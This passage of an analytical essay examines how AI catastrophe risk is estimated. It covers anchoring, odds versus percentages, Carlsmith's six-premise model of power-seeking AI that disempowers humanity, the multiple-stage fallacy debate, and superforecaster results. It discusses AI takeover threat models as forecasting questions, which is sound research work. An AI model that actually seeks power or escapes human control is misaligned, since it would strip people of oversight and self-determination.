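The experiments give this reluctance mixed support. In one that Tversky and Kahneman report, a group of people named values for 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, that they thought had a 90% chance of being too high or too low. A second group saw the median values and gave the odds that each was too high or too low. Those odds would have been 9 to 1 if the groups had agreed, but the median answer was 3 to 1, or 75%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people asked for a probability start from even odds.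 The second group was more accurate, though, because the outcomes to which the first group gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time.

Slovic and colleagues found no such reluctance when people chose the more frequent of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. More than half of the odds were above 50 to 1. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time, and when they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time. These questions had known answers, and people may be more careful about the future. Still, anyone who says that caution has made a product too low needs to identify a stage whose probability should have been higher. In the forecaster's chain, only arrival is close to certain, and raising it from 80% to 95% would increase her product only from 10% to 12%.

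### Odds instead of percentages

The tournament's organisers also surveyed the public, and found that people's estimates of extinction risk depend greatly on how the question is put. They recruited 912 college graduates through the online platform Prolific, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Bridget Williams, writing with the institute. When first asked for percentages, respondents gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, which lay between the tournament's medians for superforecasters and experts.

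The organisers then went back to the same people with ten examples of events whose probabilities are known. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Participants now had to fill in X in a "1-in-X" chance instead of giving a percentage.

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
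|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed. One argued that people mostly see odds used for lotteries and other remote chances, and percentages used for elections. Another expected a list of very unlikely events to lower the answers in any format, and proposed a test with two groups. One group would see the coin, the lightning and the newborn as percentages (50%, 0.0003% and 0.00001%). The second would give odds after seeing more ordinary examples, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) and dying in a car accident (1 in 100).

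In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, gave some evidence that the examples matter. When the researchers removed the least likely examples and asked again, several people chose the lowest number left. Karger said they may have been badly calibrated, or they may have been trying to say that the risk was very low. In the second case, 1 in 30 million would be no more literal an estimate than 2%.

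The "1 in X" format can also mislead. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers can think a 1 in 700 chance is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number, and it recommends giving a statistic in more than one format. Percentages vary between surveys too. An earlier survey of Americans by the research organisation Rethink Priorities found a median of around 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%.

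People who intend to give a low number can choose a surprisingly high percentage. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction. When the interviewer asked if that meant zero, she said it might be about 15%.

Nobody had repeated the experiment on superforecasters or experts when Karger spoke in September 2024. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity below the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect in these groups, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. If the format changed experts' answers by a factor of 100 instead of 600,000, an estimate of 3% would become 0.03%.

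An estimate of a few percent may therefore mean only "unlikely, but worth worrying about". That would give the forecaster another reason to stay at 5%, since the same description could still fit if the risk doubled to 10%. Her estimates for arrival and escape are less prone to this problem because they lie in the middle of the scale, where people have more practice with percentages.

Breaking the event into stages offers a check on both formats. Suppose one of the graduates thinks that powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 10% chance of escaping control if it does. A 1 in 30 million risk of extinction by this route then implies a 1 in 1.5 million chance of extinction after an escape, while a 2% risk implies a 40% chance, and she may not believe either figure.

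### The pattern that each bias predicts

| Bias | Where it applies | Pattern in published estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on an old total | Any decomposition | The total stays near its old value when the parts move |
| Unpacking | Lists of causes | The sum exceeds the direct estimate, by more as the list gets longer |
| Forgetting unlisted causes | Lists of causes | "Other" is too small, and the total rises when someone names a new cause |
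| Overestimating joint events | Chains of stages | The direct estimate exceeds the product because the direct estimate is too high |
| Avoiding near-certainty | Chains with very likely stages | The direct estimate exceeds the product because the product is too low |
| Using small percentages loosely | Any small probability | Answers cluster at a few percent and fall sharply when people give odds |

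The coherence gap for a list of causes should usually have the opposite sign from the gap for a chain of stages. In a chain, overestimating the whole event and underestimating each stage both put the direct estimate above the product, so the sign of the gap doesn't show which number to correct. If a group's stages multiply to 2% and its direct estimate is 6%, the direct estimate may be too high or the stage estimates too low.

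The forecaster's stages multiply to 10%, but her total is 5%. Neither of the two biases that affect chains can explain this gap, because it is in the opposite direction to the one they would produce. It could come from anchoring, a loose use of "5%", or knowledge that her stages leave out.

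## AI catastrophe estimates built from stages

Carlsmith (2021) produced the best-known estimate built from stages, and later doubled the total without changing the published stages. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* asks whether AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The systems Carlsmith considers outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from having power over people.

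| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
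| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith takes the first number from his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report, and invites readers to substitute theirs. His doubts about premise 2 come mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems could perform most tasks without planning or strategic awareness. For premise 4, he expects smaller failures to give people some warning. He gives premise 5 only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less severe than the end of human control.

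He asks readers to treat these numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

The product is also a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without satisfying every premise. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases, which would raise the estimate to 6% or 7%. Neither the product nor the adjusted estimate covers catastrophes caused by people misusing AI they control.

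He also worried that the number of premises might affect the estimate, since people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises: the systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build (35%), and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, which he rounded to the same 5%.

This agreement is weak evidence, because Carlsmith already had his 5% estimate and was trying to keep his numbers consistent. He doubts that the exercise removes much bias, since he had got used to thinking in six premises. The two versions also aren't quite coherent. Any catastrophe that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, so the shorter version should give at least 5.1%. It gives slightly less, though rounding could easily explain the gap.

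### The revision of May 2022

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new total, and the report still uses the six probabilities from 2021. Their product is about half of the new total.

If the new total is still the product of the six premises, only some changes to them could explain the revision. Raising premise 1 from 65% to 100% would lift the product only to 7.9%, so greater confidence that powerful AI is coming wouldn't be enough by itself. Even certainty about both premise 1 and premise 2 would give only 9.9%. Premise 3 or premise 5 could explain the revision alone, but only by rising from 40% to at least 78%. Raising each of the first five premises by about a seventh of its value, with premise 6 still at 95%, would also be enough.

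One clue comes from Carlsmith's replies to the reviewer Nate Soares, where he wrote that he had been thinking about revising premise 5, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment may be more closely linked than he had allowed. Setting premise 5 to 80% would bring the total to 10.3% with no other changes. It is unclear from the note whether he made this revision.

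Readers also can't tell whether he recalculated the total or made a new estimate of the whole risk. Some of the rise might come from routes to catastrophe that the six premises don't cover, since the note refers to power-seeking AI in general. If so, the new figure should be compared with a 2021 figure of 6% or 7%.

In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah put his own numbers into Carlsmith's argument and got 3%. He then decided that he had underestimated premise 4 and revised his estimate to about 4%, which implies that he raised his probability for that premise by about a third.

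### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, argues that people shouldn't estimate probabilities by multiplying the probabilities of stages. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave each a 50% chance, and 0.5⁶ is 1.6%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance of the nomination.

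Yudkowsky argues that people make three mistakes with this method. They don't fully take the earlier stages as given when they judge the later ones. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so a long enough list of stages can make any event look unlikely, which tempts sceptics to add more stages. He thinks Silver probably made the first mistake. Even people who know they should take the earlier stages as given find it hard, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes their opinion of him less than watching him do it would.

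This error can be large. Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of being strong, and that strong candidates have a 90% chance of passing each of six stages while weak ones have a 40% chance. His chance of passing the first stage is 45%, and someone who uses 45% for all six stages gets a total of 0.8%. The correct total is 0.10 × 0.90⁶ + 0.90 × 0.40⁶ = 5.7%, about seven times as high. Most candidates who pass four stages are strong, so their chance of passing the last two is 64%, rather than the 20% obtained from 45% × 45%.

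Silver's forecast is good evidence that he set the probabilities of the last two stages too low, but it doesn't show that his total was too low. If the markets were right about the last two stages and 2% was the right total at the start, the first four stages had a joint probability of 0.02 ÷ 0.74 = 2.7%, or about 40% each. Silver could have set the early stages too high, cancelling his error on the late ones. Trump did win the nomination, but one result isn't enough to tell whether his chances had been 2% or 10%.

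Yudkowsky's other example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that someone can revive them. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered each charge:

- He had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, as a footnote explained. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating a revived person would be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers.
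- He had considered other routes, such as reviving the frozen body itself, and put that one below 0.1%.
- He had avoided extreme probabilities in his first version, where "other" failures added up to 75%, but he had since fixed this.

He also denied being a motivated sceptic. He wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had chosen the probability at which he would sign up.

Conditioning properly on some thirty steps is still very hard. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that getting frozen and staying frozen would go well. If it did go well, one likely reason would be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would also reduce most of the later risks. Kaufman accepts that this difficulty is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

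He defends the general method by citing conversion funnels, in which a business estimates what share of people will complete each step towards a goal such as a purchase. In his experience, this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can count how many people complete each step and correct its estimates, and nobody can do that for AI catastrophe. Another commenter recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time. This shows that good forecasters find the method useful, but not that it improved their forecasts.

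Yudkowsky's criticisms all concern the inputs, because the product rule is a theorem. Splitting one stage into two doesn't change the result if the two new probabilities multiply to the old one. Anyone who thinks Carlsmith's 5% estimate is too low therefore has to challenge a premise or identify a route to catastrophe that his stages leave out.

Reluctance to use extreme probabilities causes the opposite error when people list alternative routes to catastrophe. If they refuse to give any route a very low probability, they inflate the total. This error is harder to catch than the one in chains of stages, because people seldom put a number on each route when they call the case for catastrophe "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough.

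### Whether safety is the default

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, applies the criticism about extreme probabilities to Carlsmith's report. He argues that someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will stay near 50% at each stage and end up near 1 in 2ⁿ after n stages, which is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is between these two figures, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%, and Soares suspects that the multi-stage format produced Carlsmith's estimate.

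Carlsmith's total fell slightly when the argument went from six premises to three. If the format alone had determined the answer, the total would have risen about eightfold. But Carlsmith was aiming for consistency, so we don't know what he would have estimated if he had started with three premises.

Soares's own answers show a milder form of the effect. His total was 77% with three premises (85%, 95% and 95%) and 69% with six. Part of the drop came from splitting the last premise, that deployed misaligned systems would cause an existential catastrophe. He gave this premise 95% as a whole, but when he judged the trillion-dollar damage and the disempowerment separately, he gave 95% to each, which multiplies to 90%. He took this as a sign that he was still too cautious about the later stages.

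Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, got 30%, while superforecasters who later judged the same premises got 1%.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 80% | 95% |
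| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 30% | 69% |

Bias from the format can't easily explain differences this large between people using the same six premises. Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's, and the three-premise version makes it easier to see where they disagree. Soares's estimate is higher by a factor of 1.3 for feasibility, 2.7 for the difficulty of building safe systems, and 4.8 for the chance that unsafe systems cause a catastrophe.

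Much of that last factor concerns how people would respond to a warning. Soares thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but couldn't kill everyone, and that society would squander any warning, as he thinks it did with the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith thinks that if an AI killed fifty million people and the world only narrowly regained control, governments might ban the research and coordinate internationally. Readers couldn't have seen this disagreement from the totals of 5% and 77% alone.

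Soares also objects to the choice of which outcome to split into stages. In Carlsmith's report, humanity loses control only if six things all go wrong, so safety is the default. Carlsmith did restate the argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe, but in that version any one of six escapes is enough, and the total is the same by construction. Soares instead imagines that survival requires at least twenty years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent, safety-conscious research culture (60%), which together give a 22.5% chance of survival. He uses these figures, which aren't his own estimates, to show that cautious-looking numbers can produce a high risk as easily as a low one.

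Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive without all three. If it had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one was missing, its overall chance of survival would rise to 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30 = 46%. The risk would still be 54%, more than ten times the estimate from the six premises. A coherent forecaster should get the same risk from both chains, and Soares recommends building both and reconciling them.

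Lifland makes a related point with an analogy from board games, where good players plan towards positions from which they are likely to win. For AI, such a position would be one in which no developer is likely to deploy a system that disempowers humanity. He thinks Carlsmith's premises lead readers to imagine one dangerous system and consider whether it would succeed. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of deploying a system that takes over, a reader who pictures one of them will say 10%, but the chance that at least one does is 65%. Carlsmith's wording covers this case because it refers to *some* systems seeking power, so Lifland's objection is to how people are likely to answer. Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in misuse and many other risks outside his subject. Lifland thought it would still help to know which situations are stable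 enough to prevent even the obvious catastrophes.

According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, Carlsmith treats catastrophe as the intersection of six conditions, while a 2022 essay by Soares treats it as the union of several, any of which would be enough. Carlsmith told Soares that nearly every story of AI takeover involves a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment, and that scenarios outside his premises account for much less than half of the risk. If he is right, including those scenarios would less than double his 5% estimate.

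He also argues that some events do require many things to happen, and that multiplying probabilities is reasonable for these. An example is winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack on New Year's Day. The stages have to match the real structure of the problem. If a common cause, such as very fast AI progress, connects several stages, he would make it a separate premise and also count the catastrophes that happen without it. The model of the strong and weak candidates did this by splitting the forecast into scenarios and then splitting each scenario into stages.

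### A newer estimate of 2.6%

The same argument resumed after the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The review lists five ways humanity might avoid losing everything to a misaligned superintelligence: nobody ever builds one (10%), ordinary training makes it safe (70%), better alignment methods make it safe (70%), a near miss leads people to shut it down (60%), or it can't defeat humanity anyway (20%). These estimates give a 2.6% chance that all five fail (0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80).

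The Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. In a defence quoted by Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, the Bulldog says that each of his numbers explicitly assumes the earlier safeguards have failed. He argues that none of those failures would make human extinction nearly certain, whereas a candidate who wins the early stages of a nomination is very likely to win the rest. He adds that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all.

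Harms replies that calling an estimate "conditional" doesn't ensure that someone has updated far enough. For the third number, the failure of ordinary training would be evidence that alignment is hard, which should reduce confidence in the better methods. Cutting that confidence from 70% to 40% would double the total to 5.2%. The Bulldog may already have allowed for this, but calling his estimate conditional doesn't show that he did.

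Harms also objects to the Bulldog's remark that the "outside view" (judging a case by what usually happens in others) suggests considerable uncertainty at many steps. He illustrates the danger with the opposite error, in which someone splits the next hundred years into single years, knows nothing in particular about 2093, and decides that a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence that year sounds reasonable. Applying the same number to every year gives a 63% chance that everyone dies within the century. Judging 2093 requires first imagining what nearly seventy years of survival would imply about the world.

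Harms mentions gradual disempowerment, unknown dangers and people misusing a superintelligence that obeys them as routes the stages leave out. The Bulldog estimates misuse separately, at 8%. Counting misuse as part of "doom" would bring his total to about 10% or 11%, so the 2.6% understates his overall pessimism about AI.

### Multiplying ranges instead of single numbers

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, ran an essay contest on AI forecasts. One entry argued that people overestimate the risk when they multiply single probabilities for each stage. It borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to "dissolve" the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when we should expect many. They argued that the average number of civilisations can be high even if there is a good chance that there are none.

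The essay uses probability estimates from 42 people for stages based on Carlsmith's premises, without the 2070 deadline or the question of whether anyone builds the AI. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each stage, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. A high answer can't make up for a low one in such a product. Four stages at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and a final stage at 100% doesn't raise the product. About half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% of them were 50% or more.

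The essay's headline estimate of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. The author converts each probability to odds, multiplies all the odds together, takes the 5,000th root (or an approximation to it), and converts the result back to a probability.

Commenters objected that this isn't the probability of the event. Suppose you win a bet if two coins both land heads. One is fair, and the other is weighted to land heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and the overall probability is their ordinary average, 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. If the bet pays $80 when you win and costs $20 when you lose, it is worth $5 on average, but someone relying on the 9% would turn it down.

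By the same rule, if the essay's 5,000 products are equally likely possible worlds, the probability of catastrophe is their ordinary average, about 9.6%. The author thought either this average or the geometric mean of odds was defensible. The geometric mean of odds has done well at pooling several people's forecasts of one event, but most of the products aren't anybody's forecast, because they combine answers from different people.

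Mixing the answers has its own effect. Suppose one person gives 10% to each of six stages and another gives 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer picks each stage's answer from either person at random, the average product is only 2.6%, because nearly every combination includes at least one of the first person's 10% answers. Mixing treats each disagreement as a separate accident, although someone who thinks AI is hard to align will probably also think it is hard to stop. In the survey, keeping each person's answers together would have made a large difference:

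| | Each person's own product | Answers mixed between people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 1.6% |

An organiser could thus move a panel's headline estimate from 17% to under 2% without any member changing an answer.

Uncertainty about the stages also doesn't lower the total by itself. Suppose two stages each have a true probability of either 20% or 60%, with both values equally likely. If the stages are unrelated, the average product is 16%, the same as 40% × 40%. If they are always both low or both high, the average product is (4% + 36%) ÷ 2 = 20%. The essay shows that an average can hide a wide spread of opinion and that a few very high estimates can account for much of that average, but it doesn't show that anyone should bet on catastrophe at 1.6%.

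### Models that calculate the total

Carlsmith could revise his total without touching his premises because a person has to do the multiplication. In a formal risk model, a computer does it, so changing an input changes the total unless something else compensates. Nuclear engineers have long worked this way. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt the approach to AI. They worked it out for cyberattacks and hope to extend it to other dangers, including loss of control. It has six steps:

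1. Choose scenarios to represent the wider risk. Each combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep those that are plausible and in which AI is likely to matter.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using past incidents where possible.
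4. Choose measurable signs of AI ability, mainly scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if an AI could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons and then answer again.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation that draws values from each expert's range thousands of times and calculates the total each time.

The simulation multiplies the probabilities of steps that must all succeed. For independent alternatives, it calculates the chance that at least one works. Suppose attackers can get into a company by deceiving an employee (20%) or by exploiting a software flaw (12.5%). Their chance of getting in is 1 − 0.80 × 0.875 = 30%. If they then have a 50% chance of installing their program and a 20% chance of collecting a ransom, an attempt succeeds 3% of the time. With 100 groups making two attempts a year and $5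 million lost per success, the expected damage is $30 million a year.

Suppose a new AI model raises the chance of exploiting a flaw to 50%. The chance of getting in doubles to 60%, and the expected damage becomes $60 million. An analyst who still expects $30 million has to find a reason to change another input, such as better defences having halved the chance of installing the program. Other people can then check that claim. The analyst could still choose 25% for that chance only to restore the old total, but others could at least see where the adjustment was made and how large it had to be.

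Murray and colleagues also avoid the mixing problem by drawing all the values in each simulation run from one expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about several steps stays pessimistic about all of them.

They also ran a small test relevant to anchoring. They falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three. A reviewer anchored to the numbers would have accepted them, but this was only one reviewer, and large errors are easier to spot than small ones.

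A calculated total can still fail to change when it should. Models of this kind often include a "leak" term for unlisted routes, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. If AI makes possible an attack that isn't in the model, their total won't change until someone adds it. The formula that Sienicki and Sienicki proposed in 2026 includes a term for existential losses outside the main chain, but someone still has to estimate that term.

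Smaller steps are easier to match with test results, but Murray and colleagues warn that experts may imagine a different attack for each one, in which case the combined estimate would not describe any attack that could happen. An expert judging a larger step can allow for routes that nobody has written down. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step when choosing its sub-steps would introduce more error than judging the step as a whole.

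Reporting risk in broad bands can also hide changes in the estimate. Murray and colleagues describe another 2025 model, by Wisakanto and colleagues, which multiplies the chances that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it and that harm follows. Its likelihood bands each span about a factor of ten. If one band ran from 1% to 10%, an estimate could quadruple from 2% to 8% without changing the published risk level.

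## Superforecasters who judged both the stages and the total

In 2022, 21 superforecasters read Carlsmith's report and estimated the probability of each of his six premises and the overall probability of catastrophe. By May 2023, after the group had grown and debated the questions, its median estimates for the premises multiplied to 0.2%, but its median direct estimate of the overall probability was 1%.

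The forecasting company Good Judgment ran the study under a contract worth $231,000. The Future Fund, which was backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, initiated the study. After FTX collapsed, Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, took over the funding.

The 21 forecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment counted as AI experts, answered the questions alone in September 2022. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other and revise their answers, and twelve more superforecasters joined. In May 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round and took the median of everyone's latest answers.

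| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Working alone, September 2022 (median) | Whole group, May 2023 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
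| Product of the six figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Total that the forecasters gave | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The final medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Those for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. The group thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people will be able to build powerful AI and will struggle to make it safe, but it was far less worried about what would happen next. They disagreed most about disempowerment, which Carlsmith considered eight times as likely as the group did.

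The group's total is almost five times the product of its medians. It is also twice the product of the first five medians, which is the implied probability of disempowerment, whether or not disempowerment counts as a catastrophe. To bring the product up to 1% by changing one premise, the group would have had to raise disempowerment from 5% to 24%. Raising any other single premise, even to 100%, would leave the product below 1%.

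The product and the total also moved in opposite directions between the two rounds. The median total more than tripled, which suggests the group had become more worried about AI, but the product of the medians fell. The medians for the first three premises rose, which alone would have increased the product by almost half, but the falls in the last three cut it by 84%.

### How individual forecasters reached their totals

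Good Judgment's survey included a question about the multiple-stage fallacy. It asked forecasters whether their product differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly to a catastrophe "from worlds where all of 1-6 are true", and in which direction. The totals they entered in the first round give a partial answer. Eighteen of the 21 gave a single number, and for thirteen of them it matches the product of their own six answers, apart from rounding. These are the other five:

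| Forecaster | Product of own answers | Total given | Total ÷ product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% | 700 |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% | 37 |
| AI expert 10 | 0.005% | 0.1% | 20 |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% | 0.75 |

Four of the five superforecasters gave a total above the product of their stage estimates, as critics of multiplying stages would expect. But the two largest gaps may be mistakes. Expert 4's total of 5% and expert 9's total of 15% each match that forecaster's own answer for disempowerment. Either match could be a coincidence, but both forecasters may have misunderstood which questions were conditional on which. Expert 10 answered every question twice, under two definitions of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged the answers, which distorts the product.

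The thirteen matches provide little evidence about whether careful direct judgement agrees with multiplication. One of these forecasters gave a total of 0.000009%, which is unlikely to have come from intuition. The forecasters evidently multiplied their stage estimates and reported the product as their total, so there are no separate direct estimates to compare.

Carlsmith's earlier reviewers mostly did the same. Nine of them gave a number for every premise, and for eight of the nine, the total is close to the product of those numbers. The exception was the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave a total of 65% although his answers multiply to 44%. He was also one of the reviewers who raised concerns about the multiple-stage fallacy.

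Expertise in AI made little difference to the superforecasters' totals. The median was 0.15% for the ten AI experts and 0.35% for the eight non-experts who gave a clear number. But totals varied widely within both groups, from roughly zero to 15% among the experts and from 0.1% to 12% among the others.

### Possible explanations for the fivefold gap

A median total can differ from the product of the medians, and Carlsmith pointed out the discrepancy himself. In the first round, the difference was in the opposite direction. The medians multiplied to 0.9%, but the median total was only 0.3%, even though most forecasters had calculated their totals correctly. Fifteen of the 21 gave at least one premise 10% or less, but which premise varied between forecasters. One put feasibility at 5%, another put the difficulty of building safe systems at 5%, and a third put the trillion-dollar damage at 0.001%.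 All fifteen therefore had low totals, while no premise had a median below 13.5%.

For medians to explain the final gap, the effect must have reversed. That could happen if forecasters who were low on one premise tended to be high on another:

| | Disempowerment | Existential catastrophe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Emil | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Farah | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Median | 5% | 40% | 5% |

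The medians for the two premises multiply to 2%, but the median forecaster's own product is 5%. The real forecasters showed the opposite tendency in September 2022. Those who gave disempowerment 5% or less had a median of 35% for the last premise, compared with 95% among the rest. The discussion may have changed this pattern, and individual answers are public only for the first round, so medians remain a possible but unlikely explanation.

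Rounding doesn't fully explain the gap either. Even if the 1% was rounded up from 0.5%, and every premise's unrounded median was 2.5 points above the published one, the product would still be only 0.4%.

Reluctance to give very low numbers seems a more promising explanation. Someone who judges the whole event directly may treat 1% as the lowest number worth giving. Thirteen of the group's eighteen clear totals in the first round were below 1%, but most of those totals came from multiplication, so the forecasters did not have to choose such low numbers directly. All the group's final medians are whole percentages, and if the platform did not accept decimals, a forecaster who believed 0.2% would have had to choose between 0% and 1%.

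Forecasters can also use very small numbers loosely. Good Judgment's original data listed one non-expert's estimate as 0.01% for several questions. After reading that forecaster's written review, Carlsmith replaced the figures with "Less than .5%", "Well below .5%" and, for one question, no answer.

Some forecasters may instead have counted catastrophes that bypass the six premises. In his review of the report, Lifland gave 30% for Carlsmith's argument and 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI, so the other routes added at most a third to the risk. For the superforecasters, the other routes would have to add 0.8 percentage points to a product of 0.2%, four times the risk from the route Carlsmith describes. Someone could hold that view, but it would be a strange basis for answering a question about whether all six premises are true.

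The last possibility is that different people answered different questions, or that the newcomers changed the medians. In the first round, sixteen forecasters had totals below 1%, including three who answered in words (one wrote "20% or around 0%"), and five had totals of 5% or more. If all twelve newcomers gave at least 1%, seventeen of the 33 forecasters would be at or above 1%, and the median could rise to exactly 1% without any of the original 21 changing their answers. But a single newcomer below 1% would then keep the median below 1%, so the newcomers are unlikely to be the only cause, though they may have contributed if others also revised their answers.

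The evidence best fits the view that the forecasters meant the 1% loosely. That would explain why the total rose as the product of the stage estimates fell, if forecasters who had calculated their first totals judged the later ones directly. It would also make the 1% a poor reason to raise the stage estimates, because the forecasters might have been equally happy with 0.3%.

The gap doesn't prove that the stage estimates are right. The 5% for disempowerment may be too low if forecasters didn't fully account for how capable and hard to control AI systems would probably be if they had already caused a trillion dollars of damage. Excessive caution about likely premises can't be the main problem, because the product would rise only to 0.5% even if the first three premises were certain.

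### Answers about AGI and a later deadline

The same project asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. In May 2023 the group's medians were 12% for AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, the group gave a 6% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 from losing control of AGI. The Future Fund had published estimates on similar questions. It also gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2100, but it put the chance of catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, at 15%.

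Multiplying the group's 40% by its 6% gives a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to catastrophe by 2200. The total risk from AGI would be higher, because AGI might arrive after 2070. AGI that arrived between 2070 and 2100 would add another 1.2 percentage points (20% × 6%) if it were equally dangerous.

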